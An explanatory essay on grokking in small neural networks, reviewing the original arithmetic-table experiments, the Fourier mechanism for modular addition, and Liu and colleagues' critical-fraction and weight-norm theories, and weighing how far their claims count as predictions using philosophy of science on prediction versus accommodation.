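# Grokking Phenomena That Theory Predicted Before They Were Observed

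## What grokking is and what was known about it by early 2022

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network. The network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training examples early, keeps failing on other examples of the same kind through a long stretch of further training, and then improves on them sharply. A group at OpenAI discovered the effect in small networks learning arithmetic tables and named it in 2021. This was surprising because a network that already answers every training example correctly has little left to correct, and practitioners expect at most small gains from further training.

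Many groups have since tried to explain the delay. Some said their theories had predicted behaviour nobody had yet reported, such as grokking on images of handwritten digits, or a network that generalizes and later loses the ability again. How much such a prediction counts depends on what the researchers already knew when they made it. Reproducing a published curve is weak evidence for a theory that was built to fit it. It therefore matters exactly what the first experiments established, and describing them requires a few terms.

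### The terms, on one task

In addition modulo 113, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and any sum of 113 or more is reduced by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, each with one right answer. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 61 comes after 60. The experimenter trains the network on a random subset of the pairs and tests it on the rest. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) both use 30% of the pairs for training, which gives about 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs.

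For each pair, the network produces 113 raw scores called logits, one for each possible answer, which a standard formula turns into probabilities. Training accuracy is the share of training pairs for which the right answer has the highest logit, and test accuracy is the same share for the held-back pairs. Random guessing scores 1 in 113, just under 1%. The test set contains only new combinations of numbers that appear in training, so a lookup table of the training pairs doesn't help on it.

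Training reduces the loss, which on this task is the average, over the training pairs, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The loss is ln 113, about 4.7, when the network spreads its probability evenly over the 113 possible answers, and it approaches zero as the probability of the right answer approaches 1. The loss can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%, because larger logits for the right answers still lower it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a typical network gets larger logits by making its parameters larger.

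Those parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The weight norm w measures their overall size and is the square root of the sum of their squares, so two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. Training starts from random weights, whose typical size the software sets by default, but an experimenter can first multiply them by a constant factor. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) defines this factor, the initialization scale α, as the ratio of the weight norm after the multiplication to the norm before, so α = 1 is the default and α = 2 doubles w at the start.

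Weight decay, whose strength is written λ, shrinks the weights during training. One way to apply it is to add a penalty of ½λw² to the loss, where w is the weight norm. AdamW, the optimizer in most of these experiments, instead shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, the settings of Nanda and colleagues, that fraction is 0.1%. Under weight decay alone, the norm would fall as w(t) ≈ w₀e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate, and would halve about every 700 steps. The loss counteracts this decay, since smaller weights give smaller logits, and training settles where the two effects balance. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes a widely observed correlation between the weight norm and the delay in grokking, but calls the causal relationship unclear.

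Nanda and colleagues observed grokking in a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. They trained it on 30% of the addition table for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here was also one optimization step. In all five runs, which differed in their random starting weights, the network had memorized the training pairs by about epoch 1,400. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

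The measured length of the delay depends on which accuracy thresholds are used. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, count the epochs from when training accuracy first reaches 99% to when held-out accuracy first reaches 98%. They chose the lower threshold for held-out accuracy because some runs stay just above 98% for a long time before improving further, and they did not want to count those as grokking. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, count from 100% training accuracy to 95% test accuracy. Delays from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

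### The original experiment

Most later work cites *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which appeared in January of that year. Power, Burda and colleagues had already presented a version at an ICLR workshop in 2021.

They wrote each task as a table of equations a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is some operation and a, b and c are bare symbols. They trained the network on part of the table and tested it on the rest, which they compared to solving a Sudoku. Of the twelve operations they tried, nine were arithmetic modulo 97, including addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials, and three used S₅, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network was a transformer with two layers, a width of 128 and about 400,000 weights, not counting the tables that turn symbols into vectors. In most experiments they used AdamW with λ = 1 and stopped after 100,000 steps.

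The best-known run is division modulo 97, trained on half of the 9,312 possible pairs. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out pairs hardly moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Power and colleagues write that held-out accuracy first rose above chance after a thousand times as many steps as the model needed to fit the training data. By the figures in their caption, the rise began after roughly a hundred times as many steps, and held-out accuracy matched training accuracy after roughly a thousand times as many. They made this run deliberately extreme by turning off weight decay and raising the budget to a million steps, to show how late generalization can begin.

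Anyone who set out to explain grokking in 2022 therefore had these results in print:

- The delay occurred on every operation that the networks managed to learn, but typically only when the training set was close to the smallest from which they could generalize within the budget. With more data the two accuracy curves moved together.
- The time to generalize grew steeply as the training set shrank. On S₅, with 25–30% of the table for training, taking away another 1% of the data raised the median time by 40–50%. If that 1% is a percentage point of the whole table, which the context suggests, then five points less data means five to eight times as many steps. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout.
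- Weight decay helped more than any other change they tried. On S₅ it more than halved the amount of data that the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. Decay toward the starting weights instead of toward zero also worked, though less well.
- Grokking did not require weight decay. The division run had none.
- Randomness in the optimization helped too, and the learning rate had to lie within a window of about a factor of ten.
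- A network could memorize exceptions and still generalize. When they replaced the answers to up to 1,000 training equations with wrong ones, the network fitted all of them and lost little accuracy on the rest of the table.

Power and colleagues took the shrinking-data result to mean that more computation could make up for less data. In ordinary supervised learning, less data means a worse final result, but here the final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of dataset sizes and only the time needed to reach it changed. Their "minimal" dataset size depends on the budget of training steps, however, so they had not shown that a sharp threshold exists below which a network would never generalize. Four months later, in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) went further, listing among the puzzles to be solved why the training time diverges as the data shrinks "toward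 a critical point". From then on, a theory of grokking had to account for a critical training-set size, and a theory that merely implied one was fitting a known result.

Nanda and colleagues later found the same pattern on the addition task at λ = 1. Networks trained on 30–50% of the pairs grokked, taking longer with less data, while those trained on 60% or more generalized at once. Networks trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs, which again leaves open whether they would have with longer training.

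Later work seems to contradict the division run, which grokked without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues report that their one-layer networks do not grok at λ = 0, although they do with dropout, a different form of regularization that switches off random units during training. Their standard run lasted 40,000 steps, against a million for the division run, so they could have missed a late transition. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) is consistent with this, finding that the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp without weight decay. However, Nanda and colleagues also looked inside the network at λ = 0 and found no sign that a generalizing mechanism was forming. They suspect that in other groups' runs without weight decay, sudden optimizer instabilities have the same effect as weight decay. The details remain open, but the division run is a counterexample to any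 theory that makes explicit weight decay the only possible cause of the transition, and it was published before any such theory.

### What was still open

The gaps in the 2022 paper matter as much as its results, since a prediction is new only if nobody had already observed what it predicts. Power and colleagues did not vary the initialization scale. They compared a weight decay of λ = 1 with no weight decay but reported no values in between, so they did not measure how the length of the delay depends on λ. All their data came from operation tables, and they left other kinds of data as a question for future work. They also did not continue training a grokked network on fewer examples.

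Their appendix notes that the loss on the held-back pairs rose for a long time before it fell. In the division run, it rose from about step 100 to step 100,000. They report no run in which accuracy rose and then fell, which is relevant to the cases in which test accuracy later falls.

They had also seen a hint of what the trained network computes. When they plotted the output layer's weights for modular addition in two dimensions, the numbers formed a circle if each number n was connected to n + 8. Nanda and colleagues worked out the full mechanism a year later for a network trained on addition modulo 113. The network converts the inputs a and b into the cosines and sines of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, for a handful of whole numbers k. It combines these using the angle-addition formulas to get the cosine and sine of 2πk(a+b)/113. The logit for each candidate answer c is a sum of terms cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113),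 which all equal 1 when c is the right answer.

A single k would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so the two together rule it out. The network studied most closely used five values of k. Removing any one of them from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still treats this algorithm as fully reverse-engineered and finds a version of it in networks that learn modular multiplication. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which other training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

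Researchers proposed explanations almost at once. Power and colleagues conjectured that noise in the optimization drives the network toward flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. In a first check on S₅, networks in sharper regions had lower validation accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Beren Millidge suggested in January 2022 that training wanders at random among the solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalizes. On 8 February, Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, argued on the AI Alignment Forum that gradient descent prefers general circuits, a circuit being an internal mechanism that maps inputs to outputs. In the comments, Rohin Shah compared the post with his own explanation and welcomed the more detailed graphs from a replication. Shah later became one of the two lead authors of the circuit-efficiency paper, so at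 least some of the thinking behind that theory dates from the first weeks after the January paper.

The formal theories came afterwards, in this order:

- May 2022: Liu, Kitouni and colleagues trace generalization to structured internal representations of the inputs.
- October 2022: Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute the delay to a weight norm that is too large and comes down slowly.
- March 2023: *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) proposes that patterns which generalize better but take longer to learn win out late in training, or in larger models.
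- September 2023: Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favours the circuit that produces larger logits for the same weight norm.
- October 2023: Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, describe a network that first fits the data with nearly fixed internal features and changes them only later.
- November 2023: *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that large initial weights and small weight decay can lead training first to an overfitting solution and then away from it.
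- May 2026: Song and Ye tie the onset of grokking to the model size at which memorizing becomes faster than generalizing.
- 2026: Jeong and colleagues treat the delay as a search for a set of internal features that they compute from the task before training.

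## How to tell a prediction from a fit to known results

Liu and colleagues published their theory in May 2022, four months after Power and colleagues had reported how steeply the time to generalize grows as the training set shrinks. Philosophers of science call building a theory to fit a known result accommodation, as opposed to prediction. They have argued since the 1840s about whether prediction supports a theory more strongly and, if so, why.

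### When a result counts as new

The best-known argument for prediction comes from Karl Popper's lecture *Science* (1957). Popper compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. An Adlerian could say that a man who drowns a child needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and that a man who dies trying to save one needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that would count against such a theory. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends passing starlight by a definite amount, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse expeditions could have found no bending. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, meaning that people who did not know the theory would have expected a different outcome.

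Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, described tests as "three-cornered fights between rival theories and experiment". In his account, a new theory improves on an old one only if it implies facts that the old one makes improbable or rules out, and if observers then confirm some of them. Someone who has seen one white swan and concludes that all swans are white has made no progress, because the conclusion predicts only more white swans. A theory of grokking that predicted only delayed generalization on one more arithmetic operation would be in the same position.

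According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), both men require that the fact be unknown when the theorist constructs the theory, although Lakatos notes that he uses "prediction" to include facts already known. The problem with this requirement is that it makes the strength of evidence depend on when the fact was discovered. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed asking instead whether the theorist used the fact to construct the theory. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory did not explain, but according to Zahar, Einstein did not use this fact to construct his theory. Philosophers call such a result use-novel.

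Use-novelty has its own problem, since it seems to make evidence depend on what the theorist was thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Worrall responds by asking whether the theorist needed the result to build the theory. His example is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light by measuring the bright and dark fringes it makes after passing through two slits. The completed theory then matches those fringes, but the match supports it only if there is independent reason to believe that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that match supports the wave theory itself.

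If researchers set a constant in a theory of grokking by fitting one training curve, the theory's match to that curve is weak support. If the theory then gives the right curve under other conditions with the same constant, the support is stronger, even if somebody had already published the second curve.

### Whether the order of events matters in itself

Several philosophers deny that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory came first. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions impress the ignorant and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and that those grounds make it stronger. If the hypothesis was only a lucky guess, he argued, its early date adds nothing. Worrall also denies that the order matters in *Prediction and accommodation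 revisited*.

A fit to known data can also give excellent support. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who averages a class's test scores and then hypothesizes that the average is the number just calculated. Mayo argues that support depends on the severity of the test, and a test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had it been false. The teacher's hypothesis passes a severe test because a false claim about the average would not have matched the scores.

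Mayo's other example is a study, which Leslie Kish described in 1959, that compared many details of how parents had raised their infants, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. Some strong correlations were bound to turn up by chance, so a researcher who searched for the strongest ones and then announced a hypothesis to fit them would not have tested it severely. Grokking research runs the same risk. Small networks take little compute to train, so a group can try hundreds of combinations of learning rate, weight decay and starting weights before it finds one that shows the behaviour it is looking for.

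Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known results, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A theory is overfitted when it is adjusted to the accidental errors in the data as well as the pattern behind them. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie builds her theory from all of it, while Penny builds hers from the first part and correctly predicts the rest. If outsiders can inspect both theories, compare how well they fit and count their adjustable constants, it makes no further difference which data each scientist used. Otherwise, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

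The order of events can be a useful clue to things readers cannot check directly, such as how much adjusting went on before publication. But it can also favour accommodation, the fitting of a theory to known results. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that data that existed before a theory are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated to support it. A milder version of this worry applies to any group that predicts an effect and then runs its own search for settings that produce it.

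### The likelihood ratio

Much of this fits into one formula. For a result E, a theory T and a rival theory R:

odds of T against R after seeing E = odds before × P(E given T) / P(E given R)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is if the theory (T) is true with how probable it is if the rival (R) is true. All the numbers in the table are invented. They are based on a reader initially giving T a 20% chance and R an 80% chance, and on T making the result 90% probable.

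| What R implies about the result | P(E given R) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of T if the result appears | Chance of T if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R implies it too | 0.9 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| R makes it unlikely | 0.05 | 18 | 82% | 3% |
| R implies nothing either way | between 0.1 and 0.6 | between 9 and 1.5 | between 69% and 27% | between 3% and 6% |

A result that both theories imply doesn't help the reader choose between them, however impressive the match looks on a graph. The second row is Popper's risky prediction, where success strongly supports the theory and failure would have nearly refuted it. The third row, where the rival implies nothing about the result, is harder to assess and probably common in a young field. The reader has to estimate how likely the result was on general grounds, and the value of the prediction depends heavily on that estimate. An effect that nobody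 had thought to look for may be very surprising, or it may be something that anyone who looked would have found.

The formula also shows why adjustable constants weaken the evidence for a theory, whether the theory or the observation came first. Suppose T contains a constant whose value determines which of ten outcomes T implies, and all ten are equally plausible in advance. Before anyone sets the constant, T gives each outcome a probability of about 0.1, so the ratio in the second row drops from 18 to 2. If someone sets the constant afterwards so that T gives the observed outcome a probability of 0.9, and then counts that as a success, they are using the same data twice.

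### Six questions for each case

The answers to six questions determine roughly where a claimed prediction falls in the table.

1. **Which came first, and what shows it?** The best evidence is a theory published before the experiment. Usually both appear in the same paper, and then readers have only the researchers' word for the order. A preprint's date is also the date of its first version, and later versions may contain new experiments. According to *State of the field*, the philosopher Michael Gardner compared lying about whether one had predicted a result with fabricating data.
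2. **Was the result visible in earlier work?** Someone may have published the curve without remarking on it, perhaps in an appendix. A theorist who had not seen it could still have predicted it honestly, but the result would be less of a surprise.
3. **Does the theory entail the result or only allow it?** A theory that is equally compatible with the result and with its opposite gains nothing from either. Many theories also entail a result only with the help of an extra assumption, and it matters whether the researchers had a separate reason for making it.
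4. **What would rivals have expected?** This fixes the bottom half of the likelihood ratio, and researchers who test only their own theory leave it out.
5. **How precise was the claim?** Eddington's case shows why this matters. Popper adds in a footnote that classical physics can account for about half of the bending, if light consists of particles. Observing some bending was therefore less telling than observing the full amount, which was 1.75 arcseconds.
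6. **Who has repeated it?** A repetition by another group, with other code and other settings, guards against the lucky configuration.

### A worked case: the critical training fraction

The theory of Liu and colleagues contains both a fit to a known result and a claim that could have failed. Their deliberately simple model learns ordinary addition, without remainders, of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. Each number i has an adjustable position Eᵢ, called its embedding, which in the simplest version is a point on a line. To answer i + j, the model adds the two positions and passes the sum Eᵢ + Eⱼ to a small network, the decoder, which outputs the answer. Because i + j and j + i count as one example, there are p(p + 1)/2 examples, or 55 for p = 10.

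Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If the embeddings satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums, so if it has learned to output 14 for 6 + 8, it will also output 14 for 5 + 9. Four embeddings related this way form a parallelogram, which allows the model to generalize.

Training can impose equations on the positions a model assigns to numbers. Liu and colleagues assume an ideal model that fits its training data perfectly and whose decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. If two training examples have the same total, the decoder must give the same output for both, so its inputs must be equal. Each such pair gives an equation between positions, and these equations can together imply others. For the numbers from 0 to 5, seven well-chosen examples out of 21 are enough to force the positions into an evenly spaced row.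 Liu and colleagues count eight, but their list includes 2 + 4 twice.

With p = 10 there are ten unknown positions. Shifting or stretching the whole row leaves every equation true, so eight independent equations are enough to fix the positions apart from a shift or stretch. The model can then correctly answer any new sum whose total it has seen in training. Each total in the training set gives one fewer equation than it has examples. A random 40% of the 55 examples is 22 examples, which cover between 13 and 14 different totals on average, so they give about eight equations, as many as the model needs. A random 30% gives only about five, and 50% gives about twelve. This count is rough because some equations may be redundant, but Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a training set determines the row and also found a sharp rise around 40%.

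They then trained networks on different fractions of the examples and measured how many of the possible parallelograms appeared in the learned positions. The number of steps the networks needed to form 95% of these parallelograms changed abruptly at about the same fraction, 0.4.

The theory also covers how long learning takes. Liu and colleagues postulate that training moves the positions to reduce a simplified loss, the sum of the squared errors in the equations, scaled by the overall spread of the positions. Departures from the evenly spaced row then shrink exponentially. The slowest to shrink falls to about a third of its size every 1/(κη) steps, where κ is the rate at which it shrinks and η is the learning rate. Removing training examples removes equations, which can lower κ but not raise it, and κ reaches zero when the remaining equations no longer determine the row. The time to generalize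 therefore grows without limit as the data shrink toward the critical amount. In trained networks the positions took about 3/(κη) steps to settle. Their paths matched the theory only qualitatively, which Liu and colleagues suggest may be because the simplified loss leaves out the decoder.

The account of the growing training time is a fit to a known result. Liu and colleagues set out to explain that result, and they chose the simplified loss themselves instead of deriving it from the loss the network minimizes. Their explanation is fairly natural, but the growing delay could not have contradicted a theory designed to produce it.

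The figure of 0.4 is more plausibly a prediction. It follows from p = 10 and the rules of addition, with no constant to adjust. Power and colleagues could not have supplied it, because all their tasks used remainders modulo 97 or rearrangements of five objects. It meets Worrall's criterion because nobody needed the measured value to construct the theory. It is harder to establish that the calculation came before the experiment. Both appear in the same paper, and its current version cites *Omnigrok*, from October 2022, so the May date does not cover everything in it.

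The match could also have failed. The trained networks might have needed 60% of the examples because the optimizer could not find the row, or they might have learned from 20% in some other way. Liu and colleagues claim that a network forms no parallelogram that its training data do not imply, with rare exceptions when the starting weights are lucky. Their networks stayed within this limit but usually fell well short of it. They were "usually far from being ideal", even with adjustments to the training that favour good representations. The theory is therefore much more reliable at predicting when a network cannot find the structure than when it will.

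The main weakness of the test is that the experimenters built the theory's central assumption into the networks by hard-coding the step that adds the two positions, so the networks did not have to discover it. The argument does not apply in this form to the tasks that Power and colleagues used. In addition modulo p, the number after p − 1 is 0 again, so equal steps along a line would return to the starting point only if every step were zero, which would put all the numbers in the same place. Liu and colleagues found that a transformer trained on addition modulo 53 arranged the numbers in a circle instead, and they suggest that the definition of a parallelogram may need to change for such cases. They also describe the 0.4 threshold as agreeing with the findings of Power and colleagues. Both found a threshold, but this is little evidence for the value of 0.4 because the tasks differ.

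The existing explanations, Millidge's random wandering and Power and colleagues' drift toward flat regions, implied nothing about the threshold's value, which puts this case in the third row of the table. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without the theory the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 10% and 90%, so the chance of finding it within five points of 40% was one in eight. If the theory, allowing for imperfect training, gave that outcome a probability of 0.6, the likelihood ratio would be about 5, which is real support, but only for a theory of the simple model.

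Liu and colleagues compare the calculated and measured thresholds for addition only at p = 10. A second value of p would have made a stronger test. By the same rough count, the equations for p = 20 become sufficient when the training set reaches about 20% of the examples, half the fraction for p = 10, and neither rival explanation gave a reason to expect that drop. They also repeated the experiment on a different task, the six rearrangements of three objects, and found an abrupt change when the training set reached about half the examples. The networks were more accurate on this task than their parallelograms could explain, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the networks must also have been generalizing in some other way.

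## Grokking on MNIST from enlarged initial weights

The threshold calculation covers only arithmetic tables, and Power and colleagues had left open whether grokking happens on other kinds of data. In October 2022, Liu and colleagues reported in *Omnigrok* that it does. They produced delayed generalization on images of handwritten digits and, more weakly, on film reviews and molecules, by multiplying a network's initial weights by a constant before training. They said a theory about the weight norm had guided them to this method.

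### The L and the U

A network's loss depends on all of its weights, but Liu and colleagues reduce it to a function of one variable, the weight norm w. For each w, they define θ(w) as the weights of that norm with the lowest training loss. The reduced training loss at w is the training loss of θ(w), and the reduced test loss is the test loss of the same weights. In practice, they find θ(w) by training the network in the usual way and rescaling its weights to norm w after every step.

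Plotted against the weight norm w, the reduced training loss looks like an L. It is high at small norms, where the network cannot produce the outputs it needs, then falls close to zero as the norm grows and stays there. In principle it cannot rise again, which is easy to show for the kind of network used on MNIST. Its hidden units, called ReLUs, pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the parameters that lead into a layer of ReLUs by 10 and dividing all the weights that lead out of it by 10 therefore changes the norm but not the function that the network computes. Larger factors can make the norm as large as one likes, so a network that fits the data at one norm has a copy that fits equally well at every larger norm.

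The reduced test loss is a U-shaped function of weight norm. It is high at small norms, where the network can't fit the data, and lowest around some middle value w_c. Above w_c it rises again, even though the training loss stays near zero. Liu and colleagues took this idea from Stanislav Fort and Adam Scherlis, who in 2019 described a shell of moderate weight norms, the "Goldilocks zone", where networks generalize better.

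The right-hand side of the U is harder to explain than the left, because a network that generalizes at w_c has a copy at every larger norm that generalizes equally well. Training may not find one of these good solutions. Many weight settings above w_c fit the training data perfectly, and the definition of θ(w) does not specify which to choose, so Liu and colleagues use whichever one their training run converges to. The U therefore depends partly on the optimizer and its starting point. Liu and colleagues call the shape "empirically common rather than provably universal".

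A rough calculation suggests why a network trained from large weights does poorly on new images. Multiplying every weight in a three-layer ReLU network by 9 multiplies its outputs by about 9³ = 729, because each layer contributes a factor of 9. The network therefore starts with very large random outputs on every image. Training needs only small relative changes to the weights to correct these outputs on the training images, so much of the random starting function remains on other images.

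The two curves explain grokking. If the norm starts well above w_c, training quickly finds nearby weights that fit the training data, and after that the training loss is so flat that it hardly moves the weights. Without regularization such as weight decay, the weights stay there and the network never generalizes. With weak weight decay, the norm shrinks slowly, and the test loss falls when the norm comes near w_c. The weaker the decay, the longer this takes. A network that starts at or below w_c generalizes quickly whatever the value of λ. Liu and colleagues call this the LU mechanism, and they argue that grokking rarely appears in ordinary training because default starting weights usually have a norm no larger than w_c.

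### A student network and its teacher

Liu and colleagues first tested the account on an artificial task. A small network with random weights, the teacher, turns lists of five random numbers into lists of five outputs. A student network with the same architecture has to learn the teacher's function from 100 examples. The student has about 11,200 parameters and only 500 output values to match, so it has more than enough capacity to memorize them. Because the outputs are numbers, not classes, they count an answer as correct if its error is below 0.01.

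As expected, the reduced test loss was lowest near α = 1, and the reduced training loss stayed close to zero from there upwards. Students were then trained for 100,000 steps without a fixed norm. Those that started at α = 0.5 generalized quickly with every value of λ. Those that started at α = 2 did not generalize with λ = 0, generalized late with λ = 0.03, and generalized sooner with λ = 1.

This is a fair check of the reasoning, but it gives little evidence about where w_c lies on real data. The teacher has α = 1, so a student can solve the task perfectly at that norm, and the bottom of the U was likely to be close to it.

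### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training. Networks with default settings learn it without grokking. Liu and colleagues mapped the reduced training and test errors (the shares of wrong answers) for many weight norms and training set sizes. With few training images, the network made almost no training errors but many test errors across a wide range of large norms. With more images, this mismatch shrank and the range of norms with low test error widened. On the map, the region of low test error is shaped like a thumb, and its tip marks the smallest number of images from which the network could generalize at any norm.

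Following the map, they used few images and large starting weights, drawing 1,000 images at random from the training set and setting α above 1. The network had three layers of weights, 200 units in each hidden layer and about 199,000 parameters, and they trained it with AdamW. Instead of the usual classification loss, they used the mean squared error between the network's ten outputs and a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. The network fitted the 1,000 images quickly, and its test accuracy improved much later. In a companion set of runs that varied λ, they used α = 9.

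The delay also grew rapidly as they reduced the number of images toward a critical value. Power and colleagues had already found this on arithmetic tasks, so the result was unsurprising by October 2022.

*Towards Understanding Grokking*, by the same group, uses a threshold of 60% test accuracy for generalization on MNIST, compared with 90% on the arithmetic tasks. The grokking runs had less weight decay and a lower learning rate in the last layer than the runs that generalized promptly. When both values were lower still, the network only memorized. Large starting weights and a small training set were therefore not enough by themselves to produce grokking.

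A reviewer suspected that the effect depended on the squared error, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the usual cross-entropy loss, the logarithmic loss already described for modular addition. The new map had the same L and U but a broader good range, which implied that the starting weights would have to be larger. They used α = 100 and a training set of only 200 images. Test accuracy rose to between 30% and 40% early in training, stayed there for a long time and then climbed to about 75%, with training accuracy at 100% throughout the climb. Since random guessing gives 10%, the network had learned something useful long before the late rise. Liu and colleagues concede that the dynamics are less clean but think it fair to call them grokking. The case is borderline, since a test accuracy of 75% is poor for MNIST.

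### Film reviews and molecules

The IMDb dataset contains 50,000 film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, on 1,000 of them. With α = 6 and λ = 1, it fitted these reviews within about 100 steps, but test accuracy did not start to improve until around step 1,000. The improvement was less sharp than on arithmetic or MNIST, and they call the signal weak. Their run with default starting weights generalized early, but it also had no weight decay, so the difference between the two runs cannot be attributed to α alone.

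QM9 is a database of small molecules. A graph network, which passes information between neighbouring atoms, was trained to predict how easily an electric field distorts each molecule's electron cloud. With 200 training molecules and α = 3, the test loss did not drop sharply until around 10,000 steps, while a network with default starting weights showed no such delay. On both IMDb and QM9, the mismatch between the training and test curves disappeared with large training sets, where the LU mechanism cannot produce grokking.

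Neither QM9 run used weight decay. On the LU account, a network that has memorized its data should stay where it is without regularization, so this run looks like a counterexample. Liu and colleagues conclude that there must be some implicit regularization, meaning that the training procedure itself draws the weights toward the good range. They may well be right, and the division run of Power and colleagues also generalized without weight decay. But their explanation requires the weight norm to fall, and Liu and colleagues do not report the norm during the QM9 runs. Without that measurement, the theory is compatible with generalization whether or not weight decay is used, so the QM9 result is only weak evidence for or against it.

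### Arithmetic at the default scale

The LU mechanism in this form does not explain the original discovery, because networks learning arithmetic grok from default starting weights. To explain this, Liu and colleagues added the idea that w_c depends on how the network represents its inputs.

The example is again the simple model of ordinary addition, whose decoder works out each answer from the sum of two positions. With p = 10, positions in an evenly spaced row give only 19 different sums, one for each possible total, so the decoder has 19 cases to tell apart. Random positions give 55 unrelated cases. Telling these apart needs larger weights, so w_c is larger for random positions than for the row. Training starts from random positions, and a starting norm that suits them is too large for the row, so the network behaves as though someone had enlarged its weights.

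To check this, they blended random positions with an evenly spaced row in varying proportions and measured the reduced losses for each blend. The blend strongly affected the test loss but only weakly affected the training loss. That weak effect on the training loss eventually moves the network toward the row, but only slowly. They then did the same for MNIST with all 60,000 images. The ideal input was an image in which every pixel equals the digit's label. Blending the real images with these ideal ones changed neither loss much. They conclude that raw pixels are already a good enough representation for a network to reach decent accuracy on MNIST without finding a better one.

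The map for addition also bears on the critical dataset size. With 45 or 55 training examples, a route of low training loss leads to the evenly spaced row. With 25 or 35 there is no such route, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the network will not generalize however long it trains. If the table is the one for the numbers 0 to 9, 35 examples are 64% of it, far above the 40% threshold for the same table in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. The map may overestimate how many examples are needed because it lets the positions change in only one way, from one random arrangement straight toward the row. Either way, its numerical thresholds are unreliable.

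They did find the expected behaviour of the weight norm in a transformer learning addition modulo 113 with Nanda and colleagues' settings. The norm rose while the network memorized, peaked during overfitting, and had fallen below its starting value by the time the network generalized.

If a large norm causes the delay, then preventing a large norm should remove it. Liu and colleagues tested this by starting the same transformer at α = 0.8 and rescaling its weights after every step to keep the norm constant. Training and test accuracy then improved together, and the delay almost vanished. This is better evidence than a correlation between the norm and the delay, because the experimenters set the norm themselves. However, they changed the starting scale and the course of the norm together, and other theories also predict that a smaller start helps. The gap between the accuracy curves can also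 close because the network memorizes later, so its disappearance does not by itself prove faster generalization.

Liu and colleagues conjectured that grokking is easiest to see where generalization depends heavily on learning a good representation from scratch. Language seems to be such a case, since a model has to learn what each word means. They added that they had not yet seen clear signs of grokking in large language models, perhaps because the best representation of a language is much messier than that of an addition table, or because a pretrained model does not start from scratch.

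### How much the MNIST result counts

The published record doesn't show whether the L and U curves came before the first successful MNIST run. The MNIST result appeared in October 2022 in two papers by overlapping groups of researchers, *Omnigrok* and a revised version of *Towards Understanding Grokking*. The revision, dated 14 October, claims to show "for the first time" that grokking occurs on mainstream benchmark datasets. The first version, dated 20 May, appears not to contain the experiment. An appendix to the revision, on a different MNIST experiment, cites a web page that the group consulted on 29 July, so they were probably working with MNIST over the summer. This evidence is consistent with the theory and the experiment developing side by side over a few months.

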